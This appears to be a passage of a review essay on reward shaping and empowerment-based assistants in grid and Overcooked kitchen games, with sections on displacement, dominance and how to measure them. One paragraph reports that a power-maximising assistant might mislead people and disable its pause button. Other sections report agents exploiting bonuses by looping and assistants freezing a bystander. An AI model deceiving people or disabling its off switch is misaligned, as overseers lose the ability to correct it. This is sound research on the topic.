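Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace mutual information with something closer to the everyday meaning of power, the ability to achieve many different things. Let V(g) be the probability that a human would reach goal g if they had that goal. The assistant estimates it for every goal in a large set, allowing for human mistakes and for its own plans. The human's power in bits is

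W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over all the goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that makes reliable options count for more. A human who is sure to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. With ζ = 2, two sure options give X = 2, or 1 bit of power. If the human can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

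The assistant's reward combines this quantity over everyone affected and over time, and includes nothing for completing a task. The assistant gives higher probability to actions with higher expected reward, rather than always taking the best one, as a precaution in case the measure omits something important about power.

Allowing for human error changes what the assistant should offer. Standard empowerment never falls when someone gets another option, but in Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose wrongly more often from a longer menu. The best menu there has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. The assistant also gains by committing itself, for example by labelling its buttons and acting as labelled, because a person who doesn't know what a button does can't use it to get what they want.

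Some of the other incentives are less welcome. If a human gives the wrong order one time in ten, the assistant asks for confirmation twice before obeying. It asks more often if it gives weight to the human's future power, because the human keeps the decision while the order is pending. It may mislead people about each other's intentions when that leads them to cooperate. It would usually leave its pause button working, but it might disable the button if the human could achieve almost nothing without the assistant. Heitzig and Potham derive these behaviours from small models on paper and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

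The paper's one experiment with learning used a small grid in which a locked door separated a simulated human from a goal that the assistant didn't know. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the doorway. Stepping aside was part of the optimal policy because a human who can't get through the door can't reach the goals behind it.

In this project, Heitzig and Potham used potential-based shaping only to train the simulated human. Before training the assistant, they trained the simulated human to reach each possible goal, and they sped this up with a potential equal to minus the human's distance from the goal. They stress that the assistant's own reward contained no shaping. This makes sense because the simulated human already had the right reward and needed only to learn faster, whereas the assistant needed a different reward.

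### Two people in the room

Every example so far has had one human whose control counts. Yang and colleagues added a second in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that has no reason to consider the bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a target square, though in some versions they must touch a key first. They can occupy the target together, so both can earn their rewards.

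The assistant has different abilities in each of four environments. In one it walks and can push or pull the blocks next to it, and in another it can only push them. In a third it has no body and can move any block on the grid. The fourth also lets it freeze the bystander for four steps. Yang and colleagues first trained the simulated people alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then held the people's policies fixed and trained the assistant to increase the user's control, using four measures in turn: empowerment, the 2020 variance measure and two ways of counting the states the user can reach.

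In an example grid from each environment, all four measures produced an assistant that reduced the bystander's empowerment and reward. In the push-and-pull grid, the user starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant pushes the box into a hallway, which frees the user and traps the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way without pushing the box. In the last environment, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on.

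Yang and colleagues then created 110 layouts of the push-and-pull grid by varying the positions of the key and the targets. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the target was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

Yang and colleagues chose atypical layouts to make the contrast as strong as possible. They designed the grid around a narrow passage and placed the user in a corner, and they say that disempowerment needs a bottleneck of this sort. Their bystander also can't learn to avoid the assistant. However, the kitchens in Overcooked have many bottlenecks, and households often have more than one person.

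The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, which rewards the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander's reward was significantly higher, and the user's significantly lower, than with an assistant that served only the user.

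An assistant that maximizes a sum can still sacrifice one person for another. Suppose an action raises the user from two sure options to eight and reduces the bystander from two to one. The user goes from 1 bit to 3 and the bystander from 1 bit to 0, so the sum rises from 2 to 3 and the assistant takes the action. Heitzig and Potham's reward falls as the sum of 1/X over people rises, where X is each person's number of sure options. Here that sum goes from 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, so the assistant refuses. They chose this form so that no gain to someone who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last one. They have tested it in training only with a single human, so it is not yet known how much the user would lose when the reward protects a bystander.

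## Whether the guarantee survives actual training

Adding a potential-based shaping term to any reward leaves the same policies optimal. But training stops when time or money runs out, usually before the learner reaches an optimal policy, and the theorem doesn't cover how the policy changes during training. Two shaping rewards with the same optimal policy can still lead a learner to very different policies.

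PPO, the method behind many Overcooked assistants, learns from stretches of play without waiting for the return of a whole episode. It compares what followed each action with the prediction of a second network, called the critic, and gives less weight to later prediction errors. With the common settings of γ = 0.99 and a further factor of 0.95 per step, an error 50 steps after an action has about 5 per cent of its full weight, whereas discounting alone would leave it 60 per cent. A deduction that comes 50 steps after a pass therefore does little to offset the reward for passing, unless the critic already predicts it.

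Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that if the critic predicts the unshaped value minus Φ for each state, its prediction error after every action is the same with shaping as without. This is the neural-network counterpart of Wiewiora's result about initial estimates. But the critic has to learn Φ from experience, and until it does, shaping changes what PPO learns.

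### Pay for standing still

The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets measures progress and is zero if nothing changes. The second part, the per-step term, applies even then. It subtracts reward when the potential is positive and adds reward when the potential is negative. In the passing example, with a potential of 20 and γ = 0.9, it subtracts 2 points for each step the human holds the ingredient.

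Khabibullaev and Dandekar work through the negative case in a maze whose goal is 12 squares from the start. The potential is minus the fraction of the path remaining, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at the start, turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, receives 0.01 per step. It collects 3.24 points of shaping reward by the time limit of 324 steps, while an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects only about 1.1.

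With discounting, the order reverses, and standing still earns 0.96 while reaching the goal earns 1, as the theorem requires. The per-step term is therefore harmless in the discounted return, but it distorts anything computed from undiscounted rewards, including the totals that designers often watch during training.

Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the shaping reward on the last step from positive to negative. When the agent reaches the goal, it loses the potential it has built up, which reduces its reward on that step by about 0.92. The task reward for a 20-step success is about 0.94, so the agent receives almost no net reward for the step that should encourage it most.

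### Endings and rescaled rewards

When all other potentials are negative, giving terminal states a potential of zero means that every ending, good or bad, raises the potential. Suppose the maze contains lava, which ends the episode with no task reward. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for stepping towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has seldom reached the goal early in training has mostly received the +0.5, so it may learn to step into the lava at first.

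An episode that runs out of time stops in an ordinary state, whose potential is not set to zero, so the last term of the sum remains. After 324 steps, discounting reduces this term to about 0.04 times the state's potential. If all potentials lie between −1 and 1, the term can change the gap between two policies by at most about 0.08, compared with a discounted value of nearly 0.8 for reaching the goal in 20 steps. This bound holds for every path through the maze, so it also covers agents without memory that see only part of their surroundings, whereas the original theorem is about policies that depend on the full state.

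Rescaling rewards can weaken the guarantee more than the time limit does. Training programs often divide rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary, and some also cap them. If the divisor changes between a pass and the delivery, the bonus and the deduction no longer cancel.

A cap can even reverse a choice. If v is 12 in the passing example and the program limits each step's reward to between −12 and 12, the +18 for passing becomes +12. The delivery brings 12 − 20 = −8, which is within the limits. Passing now returns 12 − 7.2 = 4.8 and working alone still returns 9, so displacement becomes the better choice even though the potential favours passing. Without the potential, the cap would have changed nothing and passing would have returned 10.8.

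### Two mazes and 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar then measured these effects in 160 training runs. They preregistered the conditions, measures and statistical tests for 150 of them, and added the last 10 after seeing the results.

Each maze is a 9 × 9 grid with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner and a barrier between them that has a single gap. The barrier is a wall in one maze and lava in the other, and its position changes every episode. The agent sees a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares and has no memory. Every run used the same PPO settings and lasted 3 million steps, with ten runs for each combination of maze, view and reward.

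One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the barrier. For comparison, a third scheme gave a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance but deducted nothing for an increase. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, where 1 would mean success from the start.

| Maze and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
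|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava maze. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the narrower view (p = 0.007). Unshaped agents in this maze soon learned to avoid the lava and then failed to find the gap. They had not crossed in 88 per cent of the episodes in which they ran out of time. The shortest path runs through the gap, so this potential supplied the information that unshaped agents lacked.

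The straight line often runs into the barrier. That potential brought no detectable benefit in the lava maze, and in the wall maze with the narrower view it made learning slower than no shaping (p = 0.002). A potential can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be worse than no shaping for a training run of fixed length.

More agents also died with the straight-line potential. Over the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava, compared with 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent with no shaping. With the narrower view, the figures were 58, 43 and 19 per cent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the terminal rule, though they class the death rates as exploratory.

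They also tried lowering the straight-line potential on squares next to the lava. Agents learned no faster, and 56 per cent of early episodes still ended in death. The reduction couldn't apply to the fatal step itself, because the potential there has to be zero. It also lowered the potential around the gap, which has lava on either side and is the only way through.

The agents trained with the plain bonus did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 points each time. Repeating this indefinitely has a discounted value of about 2, more than twice the task reward for reaching the goal. In tests, the agents looped in nearly every episode. The converse of the theorem allows for this, since the bonus had changed the task.

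The loops that appeared with a true potential are harder to explain. In the wall maze with the narrower view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs never learned, although every unshaped run did. Nearly all the training episodes in those three runs ran out of time. The agent collected a total of 2.51 to 2.77 points in the episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in the few where it reached the goal. This suggested that the per-step reward for standing still caused the loops.

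Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the 10 extra runs to test this explanation, adding 1 to the potential so that agents lost points for standing still. Agents now scored lower in episodes that ran out of time than in successful ones, but 2 of the 10 runs still never learned, and the trained agents looped about as often as before, so the per-step term can't be the whole explanation. The critic may have been unable to learn the potential from a 5 × 5 patch, because the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole maze. Rescaling the rewards may also have contributed. The experiments tested neither possibility, and with so few failed runs, the cause is still unknown.

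### From a maze to a kitchen

An assistant with a fixed partner faces a one-player problem, and many assistants train with PPO, so the single-step arithmetic applies directly. The maze results may not apply, because experiments without a partner couldn't show which equilibrium a pair reaches or how a person responds to an assistant's early mistakes. Overcooked episodes also always run for 400 steps, so the assistant can't collect a reward by ending one early, as the maze agents could.

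No experiment has yet tested the following inference about kitchen games. A badly scaled potential could teach an assistant to wait. Suppose a designer counts the interactions still needed to serve a soup and sets the potential to −20 for each. With nine interactions left, the potential is −180, and with γ = 0.99, the assistant receives 1.8 points per step for standing still. In 12 steps, that adds up to more than the 20 points for serving a soup. The assistant also receives about 20 points whenever its partner completes an interaction. A critic that had learned the potential would cancel these shaping rewards, but an assistant early in training might stand idle for a long time while its partner cooks.

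A potential that rises as the assistant gets closer to the pot could teach it to crowd the human, because the assistant is rewarded for approaching even when the human is standing there with an onion. Measuring distance by the shortest path around the counters would not solve this, because the human is a moving obstacle. A potential that took the human's position into account might solve it.

The assistant could unlearn either habit given enough experience with a partner who never changes, but a partner who is also learning may adapt to the habit before the assistant unlearns it. For example, a human who starts with an assistant that waits may learn to do everything alone, which leaves the assistant fewer chances to discover that helping increases the reward. The bad potential in Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game had a similar effect.

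### Bonuses that fade

Most Overcooked studies reward events, such as putting an onion in the pot, instead of using potentials, and they often reduce these rewards during training. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give one such schedule in detail in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Their method, HSP, is one of those that Biswas and colleagues tested in Counter Circuit.

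HSP trains a pool of partners, then trains an assistant to play with them. Over the assistant's 100 million training steps, a multiplier on the bonuses falls from 1 to 0, except in the Distant Tomato kitchen, where it falls only to 0.5. The two players there can make onion soup or tomato soup, but a mixture earns nothing, so they have to agree on which to make.

The ordinary partners in the pool train for 10 million steps with the usual bonuses of 3 or 5 points per event. These bonuses are set to fade over 100 million steps. If the fade is linear, they are still at 90 per cent of their starting value when the partners' training ends, so the assistant learns to suit partners that were never trained on the team reward alone.

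A fading bonus is not potential-based shaping. While its multiplier is above zero, the policy that earns the most shaped reward may not be the best one in the original game. In the passing example with v = 9, working alone returns 9 and passing returns 8.1. Adding a bonus of 2 for a pass, with multiplier w, raises the return from passing to 8.1 + 2w, which is more than 9 when w is above 0.45. If w falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 100 million steps, the assistant has an incentive to pass for the first 55 million steps and only the remaining 45 million to unlearn it. If w stops falling at 0.5, passing still returns 9.1 at the end of training and remains the optimal policy under the shaped reward.

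When the multiplier reaches zero, the assistant is at least training on the right reward. But it starts that stage from a policy shaped by the bonuses, and nothing guarantees that it will move to the best one. This may be an advantage for a designer who wants passing, since the assistant can keep the habit after the bonuses end, although the theorem can't be used to predict for how long.

Yu and colleagues also use event rewards to imitate people with unusual preferences. They train some partners on randomly chosen rewards of −10, 0 or 10 for events such as picking up an onion, and never on the usual shaping bonuses. One of these partners might avoid onions altogether, and the assistant has to learn to work with it. Potential-based shaping would have left every partner with the same optimal policies, whatever numbers the researchers drew.

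Designers could turn many event bonuses into potentials. Instead of giving 3 points for each onion, a designer can give the state a potential of 3 for every onion in a pot. Placing the third onion raises the potential to 9, each step of cooking then subtracts 0.09 from the reward at γ = 0.99, and lifting the soup out subtracts 9. The designer can fade this potential too, provided that each deduction uses the value from the step before. *MARS-RA*, which bases its potential on judgements of who is contributing, is one of the few projects to have tried the potential form in Overcooked.

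Event bonuses remain common in newer work. Ahmad and colleagues give 3 points for putting an onion in the pot and add a separate reward for making the assistant's learned skills differ from one another. The weight on the second reward falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so it also never reaches zero.

### Paying for hand-overs

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested a bonus for handing over items. They trained 12 teams of three programs in each of two Overcooked kitchens. The programs received extra reward whenever one of them put down an item and another picked it up shortly afterwards.

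In Pipeline, where the ingredients must pass along a chain of players, teams with the bonus averaged 48, compared with 105 for teams without it. In a three-player version of Asymmetric Advantages, they averaged 108, compared with 177. The results also varied much more from team to team. Some teams repeatedly exchanged items without making progress on the soup, while others largely ignored the bonus. Sheng and Paleja don't count how many teams did each.

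These scores appear to include the ordinary cooking bonuses of 3 points per onion and 5 per soup, because some of the best scores in the paper's other experiments aren't multiples of 20. The best score in Cramped Room, for example, is 315, which fits nine complete soups at 34 points each plus three more onions in a pot. If the bonuses are included, the gap in deliveries may differ somewhat from the gap in scores.

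Biswas and colleagues had added a hand-over reward with no apparent loss of task reward. They counted only constructive hand-overs, which may explain why their result differed from Sheng and Paleja's, although the games and learning methods also differed. A potential would remove the gain from passing an item back and forth, without needing such a filter. Sheng and Paleja didn't test a potential, so their experiment is evidence against a crude bonus but doesn't show that a potential would have worked better.

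The paper proposes instead to reward a player for influencing its teammate. One predictor estimates, from the current state, how likely the teammate is to take a useful-looking action within the next four steps. A second predictor makes the same estimate but also takes into account what the player has just done. If the second estimate is higher, the player receives the difference as a reward. Teams trained this way scored 156 in Pipeline and 196 in Asymmetric Advantages, above both the plain teams and the hand-over teams.

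In Pipeline, a window of four steps gave scores about 32 per cent higher than a window of one, because teammates often need time to walk into position. With a window of seven, scores were lower than with a window of one, probably because the predictors credited players with actions their teammates would have taken anyway.

This reward isn't potential-based either, and it can encourage influence that doesn't help with the task. A player can change what a teammate does by blocking its way as well as by handing it an onion. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge this, and they keep the reward's weight small so that the score dominates once deliveries become frequent.

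### Shaping with one discount factor and learning with another

*SAT-MARL* describes potential-based shaping but departs from it by using a discount factor of 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for most of the learning. Its agents carry items between 25 machines in a simulated factory, and their only reward comes from the shaping. The potential rises by 1 for each finished task, falls by 0.1 for each step, and in some versions also falls for collisions, wrong turns and use of the wrong machine.

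With a shaping factor of 1 and no final deduction, an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and does not lose it later. The differences in potential act as ordinary rewards, discounted like any others. The agents needed this departure from standard potential-based shaping because they had no separate task reward. If the shaping factor had matched the discount factor and the final potential had been zero, every policy would have had the same return, and finishing tasks would have been no better than standing still.

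The penalties therefore changed the agents' aims, as the researchers intended. With four agents, the penalties reduced violations without slowing the work, but with eight they slowed it. Introducing them gradually often recovered some of the lost speed. This is the reverse of the Overcooked schedules, which start with the extra rewards and then phase them out.

The researchers conclude that the mismatch had little practical effect, citing another experiment in which both factors were 1 and the potential returned to zero at the end. But that experiment used six agents and added an emergency signal at which they had to freeze, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. Every policy in it should also have had a return of zero, by the telescoping sum, yet agents that received the penalties gradually still learned to finish their tasks. They may have learned from the early rewards without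 connecting them to the deduction at the end.

### Language models as designers and as learners

Designers can now ask a language model to write the shaping reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for PPO agents in small mazes and robot simulations. The models wrote ordinary code and didn't have to use a potential, so the rewards had no invariance guarantee. One recurring fault was a reward the agent could keep collecting without finishing the task.

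In a maze with a key and a locked door, the success rate rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent after the language model revised its reward in response to short test runs. In a small lava maze, however, agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time without shaping, 38 per cent with the model's first reward and 54 per cent after revision. Asking the model for a potential instead of a free-form reward would at least keep such mistakes from changing the task, but they could still slow learning, as the straight-line potential shows.

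A designer can also use differences in potential to train a language model itself, such as an assistant that acts over many steps. The state is the whole conversation so far, including the results of any actions, and the potential might be an estimate of the chance of success. The one-player theorem applies if the user's way of responding stays fixed, the potential depends only on that state, and the final potential is zero. Shaping then changes the total reward by the same amount for every attempt at the same request.

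Many training methods for language models score several attempts at the same request and subtract the average score from each. If the method scores only whole attempts, this subtraction removes the shaping, so the potential has no effect on learning. The potential can help only if it affects the credit for individual steps, and then the guarantee depends on how the method assigns that credit.

Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of success, set to zero when an attempt ends, and two attempts start at 0.5. The first rises to 0.9 after one step and then fails. The second drops to 0.3 and then succeeds, for a reward of 1. If training credits each step only with its own change in potential, the opening step of the failed attempt gets +0.4 and that of the successful attempt gets −0.2, so training reinforces the wrong one. If it also credits each step with everything that follows, with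 no discounting, the totals are 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and −0.2 − 0.3 + 1 = +0.5. The difference is 1, the same as without shaping. Rescaling the rewards separately at each step would distort this difference, because the later deductions would no longer match the earlier gains.

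## How help, dominance and displacement are tested

Given a reward and a fixed partner, a computer can check whether shaping has changed the optimal policies, so this test needs no human players. Whether an assistant helps depends on how people fare when they play with it. The two tests can give conflicting results. In the passing example with v = 9, correct shaping preserves an optimal policy that displaces the human, whereas a large enough bonus for passing changes the optimal policy so that the human takes part.

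### Solving a small game exactly

To check shaping, the designer starts with a game small enough to solve, such as a tiny kitchen with one pot and a short episode. A program lists every state, counting the time left as part of the state, and holds the partner's policy fixed. It then works backwards from the end to compute the return from each action in each state. The designer runs the program once with the original reward and once with the shaping reward added.

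The same actions should be best in every state with and without shaping, including any ties. A stricter check is whether shaping lowers every return from a state by exactly that state's potential. Suppose v is 12 and the potential is 20 when the human holds the ingredient. That state is worth 12 without shaping and should be worth −8 with it, while passing from a state with zero potential should return 10.8 in both cases. If a programmer mistakenly shapes with a factor of 1 while the learner discounts by 0.9, passing returns 12.8. Passing is still the best choice, so finding the error requires comparing the returns.

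A full kitchen may have too many states for this. The designer can still add up the discounted shaping rewards in each recorded episode and confirm that the total equals the negative of the starting state's potential.

The exact solution shows which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. To test that, the designer trains several assistants with the same partner for the same number of episodes, using different rewards built from one signal. In the passing example, the signal is whether the human holds the ingredient. When the human holds it, a good potential is 20 and a reversed potential is −20. A plain bonus adds 18 for a pass and is never subtracted later.

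The table gives the expected results. The last column applies when v is 12, the human always delivers, the learning rate is 0.5, and the assistant starts with the correct values for the return from working alone and the extra reward for a pass.

| Extra reward | Best choice when v = 9 | Random passes needed before passing looks better when v = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Work alone | 3 |
| Good potential | Work alone | 0 |
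| Reversed potential | Work alone | 5 |
| Plain bonus | Pass | 0 |

When v is 12, the good potential and the plain bonus both produce an assistant that passes from the start. They differ only when v is 9. The reversed potential shows how much the choice of potential matters. If assistants trained with it learn to pass just as quickly, the game was too easy to show whether the potential steers learning. The designer should score every trained assistant by its return in the original game, because the shaped totals aren't comparable.

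Devlin and Kudenko came close to this design when they tested a good potential, a bad potential and plain bonuses in a coordination game simple enough to analyse by hand.

### What the team score leaves out

Studies with human partners often report little besides the score. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played Overcooked with an assistant that predicts its partner's next move. The assistant earned a higher average reward than two simplified versions of itself in all five layouts. When a soup is ready and the assistant expects the human to deliver it, it can start on the onions for the next pot instead. This can avoid displacing the human, but the average reward doesn't show how often it happened. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also compares its assistants by total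 reward, both with a human model and with people.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues looked for cooperation in the record of each game. Their software describes every state as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready", and every action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. It uses these descriptions to find the constructive hand-overs described earlier.

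Four existing assistants, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, were tested in Counter Circuit. Their first partner was a script that kept putting onions on the middle counter, so the assistant only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE scored 36 and averaged 0.6 constructive hand-overs, compared with about 4.4 if it had followed the plan. It ignored 89 per cent of the script's attempts to start a hand-over, and MEP ignored 76 per cent. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero.

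Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. In Counter Circuit, the assistants ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of the hand-overs that people tried to start. The same assistants ignored only 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, so they can evidently accept hand-overs when they have no other way to score.

These percentages probably overstate how often the assistants turned down an offer. Any onion placed on the counter counts as an attempt, but a player may put one down to free their hands or because they picked it up by mistake. The measure can also miss real help. In the paper's search-and-rescue example, a nurse gives a medical kit to a colleague to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a patient. The software would reject this as passing an object back and forth unless the researchers added a label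 showing the transfer's purpose.

Counting hand-overs alone also can't detect displacement. The count is zero both when the assistant fetches every onion and serves every soup and when two cooks work at separate pots, each making half the soup. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count what each player did.

### Counting each player's work

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, counted each player's deliveries. People who played 20 episodes with a trained program in Cramped Room made a growing share of the deliveries, while the team's score stayed flat.

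The comparison groups help explain the flat score. Two copies of the program delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, well above the score of the program paired with a person. Pairs of people, who had to work out their strategy from scratch, improved steadily over the 20 episodes. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the people who played with the program were probably learning too, but that its ability to do most of the task alone hid their progress. If so, the score reflected neither the change in who did the work nor the improvement in the human's play.

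The rules for discarding data could also hide displacement. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded anyone who was inactive for at least 97.5 per cent of the time or who left the web page for most of an episode. This is sensible in an online study with paid participants, but someone whose partner does everything may well stop pressing keys. The exclusions removed 6 of the 29 people who played with the program and 4 of the 40 who played with another person. The numbers are too small to show that the program drove people to give up, but a study of displacement should report such cases instead of dropping them.

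Researchers need a baseline for each person as well as a count of every step. Someone who serves two soups with the assistant might have served four with a slower partner, or might never have wanted to serve any.

### Letting people choose the division of labour

Researchers can find out which jobs people want by letting them decide what their partner does. For *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez built such a partner by training a single program with many different rewards. Each dish earned both players 1 point. The program also earned an individual bonus whenever it potted an onion, put soup in a dish or delivered it. At the start of each training episode, the researchers drew the size of each bonus at random from a normal distribution centred on zero and gave the program these numbers as input. After training, a person could change the program's behaviour by changing the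 numbers.

These bonuses aren't potential-based, and they change which policy is best. The "encourage" setting for delivery rewards displacement, because the program earns 3 points, before discounting, for plating and delivering a soup itself but only 1 if the human does it. The "discourage" setting penalises displacement, because the program loses 1 point if it does the work and gains 1 if the human does.

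In a first experiment, 59 people played 45-second rounds with this program, with every setting at neutral, and with one trained by ordinary self-play, and said which they preferred. In four of the five layouts, teams with the new program scored significantly higher and most people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all the jobs with bonuses, so varying the bonuses gave the other cook little useful practice.

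The 116 people mentioned earlier took part in the second experiment, which also included a version of the partner with hidden settings. The table shows how much higher they rated the other two versions than this one on the 21-point scale, after adjusting for score.

| Rating | Visible settings | Settings the player controls |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
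| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings was enough to make the partner more predictable, but people rated it more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. An extra dish per round raised each of those two ratings by about 1.2 points, and control raised them slightly more. On every layout, most people were predicted to choose the controllable partner for their final round.

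In three layouts, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when another setting would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. People may also have been keeping a job for themselves, but we can't rule this out because nobody asked them which jobs they wanted. A displacement study needs that baseline, and could get it by asking "Which jobs would you like to do?" before each round.

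### Measures that point in opposite directions

Laidlaw and colleagues counted it as a success when AssistanceZero reduced the number of building actions the human needed. In a kitchen study, a similar fall in the human's actions could count as displacement.

Yu and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they tested HSP with people in a kitchen called Many Orders. HSP took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot per game, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for three other assistants. Yu and colleagues treated this as better cooperation because the other assistants tended to ignore that pot. The team scores support this interpretation, at about 383 with HSP and at most 324 with the others. If the score had been no higher with HSP, the extra soups could equally have been ones the human would otherwise have taken.

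A measure of coordination can also reward dominance. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave an Overcooked assistant an extra action that decides whether its partner prepares ingredients or serves soup. The partners were programs that worked at different speeds on the two jobs, and the researchers judged the assistant partly by whether each partner spent more time on its faster job. An assistant with a memory, trained with many partners, did better on this measure and scored higher than assistants that had no memory or trained with a single partner.

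This is efficient management, but the partner has no say in which job it does. That hardly matters for a simulated cook with no preferences. A person who handles onions quickly but would rather serve might object, and neither the score nor the match between jobs and speeds would show that objection.

To test for dominance, researchers could ask people to use the left pot in some rounds and the right pot in others, without telling the assistant. If the soup always ends up in the same pot, or the score drops sharply whenever people use the other one, the assistant's habits are determining the outcome.

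### Copies, models, partners that adapt, and people

The choice of partner can change which assistant looks best. The table gives Biswas and colleagues' results for Counter Circuit, with the number of constructive hand-overs in brackets.

| Partner | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the assistant | 120 (10.2) | 100 (1.1) | 120 (1.8) | 60 (0) |
| A human model | 100 (7.5) | 140 (1.1) | 160 (4.5) | 100 (6.0) |
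| People | 76 (1.9) | 50 (0.9) | 41 (1.4) | 23 (1.0) |

HSP scored highest with the human model and COLE tied for last, but with people COLE came first and HSP third. All four assistants scored lower with people than with the model. The change in ranking matters more, because a researcher who relied on the model would have picked the wrong assistant.

Testing an assistant with a copy of itself can't show whether an unfamiliar partner would cope with its habits, because the copy shares them all. A model of human play is a harder test, but Yu and colleagues found that the models in common use cover only a narrow part of how people play. In Coordination Ring, FCP, MEP and HSP all scored between 160 and 165 with such a model. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, with a scripted partner that only potted tomatoes, HSP scored 278, and the other two scored 16 and 20.

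The result of a test with a scripted partner can depend heavily on the details of the script. Yu and colleagues also paired HSP with a script that kept putting onions on the counters of Counter Circuit, and the pair scored 107.5. Biswas and colleagues' script did much the same in that kitchen, and HSP scored zero with it. The scripts, training runs and game settings weren't identical, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a test this sensitive to its script isn't a reliable guide to how an assistant treats people.

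Unlike a person, none of these partners learns during play. Biswas and colleagues designed *NestRL* to train assistants for partners that change their behaviour in response to the assistant. They started with fixed programs that each follow one recipe, and trained a set of adaptive partners to work with those programs. They then froze the adaptive partners and trained the assistant to work with them. The underlying theory models the assistant as reasoning about a partner who is also reasoning about the assistant.

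Earlier methods succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes with fixed partners but in only 35 to 56 per cent with new adaptive ones, compared with 82 per cent for the NestRL assistant. When Biswas and colleagues trained the earlier methods with adaptive partners as well, their success rates rose to between 68 and 92 per cent, so the improvement came mainly from the training partners, not the network design. Pairs of programs that learned together succeeded in every episode with each other but in less than 19 per cent of episodes with unfamiliar partners.

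NestRL had an advantage with the new adaptive partners because they came from the same training process as the ones it had practised with, so the test with people is better evidence. Twenty-five people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest earlier method. They delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). With NestRL, success also rose over a round, and people felt less rushed and rated their partner as more adaptive.

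With the simulated partners, NestRL usually succeeded by leading. It committed to a recipe first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and when it did, the partner adopted that recipe 84 per cent of the time. Someone has to choose first, because nothing gets made if both players wait. But a partner who preferred a different recipe would have had little chance to make it.

NestRL did learn to give way in one situation, when partners differed in which recipes they could make. It picked up one ingredient and watched how the partner reacted. In 61 per cent of episodes where the partner couldn't use that ingredient, it switched to a recipe that suited the partner. Every dish earned the same reward whichever recipe the partner preferred, so NestRL had learned to respond to what a partner could do rather than what the partner wanted. A test of whether it dominates people in this sense could give each human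 player a secret favourite recipe and count how often the pair made it.

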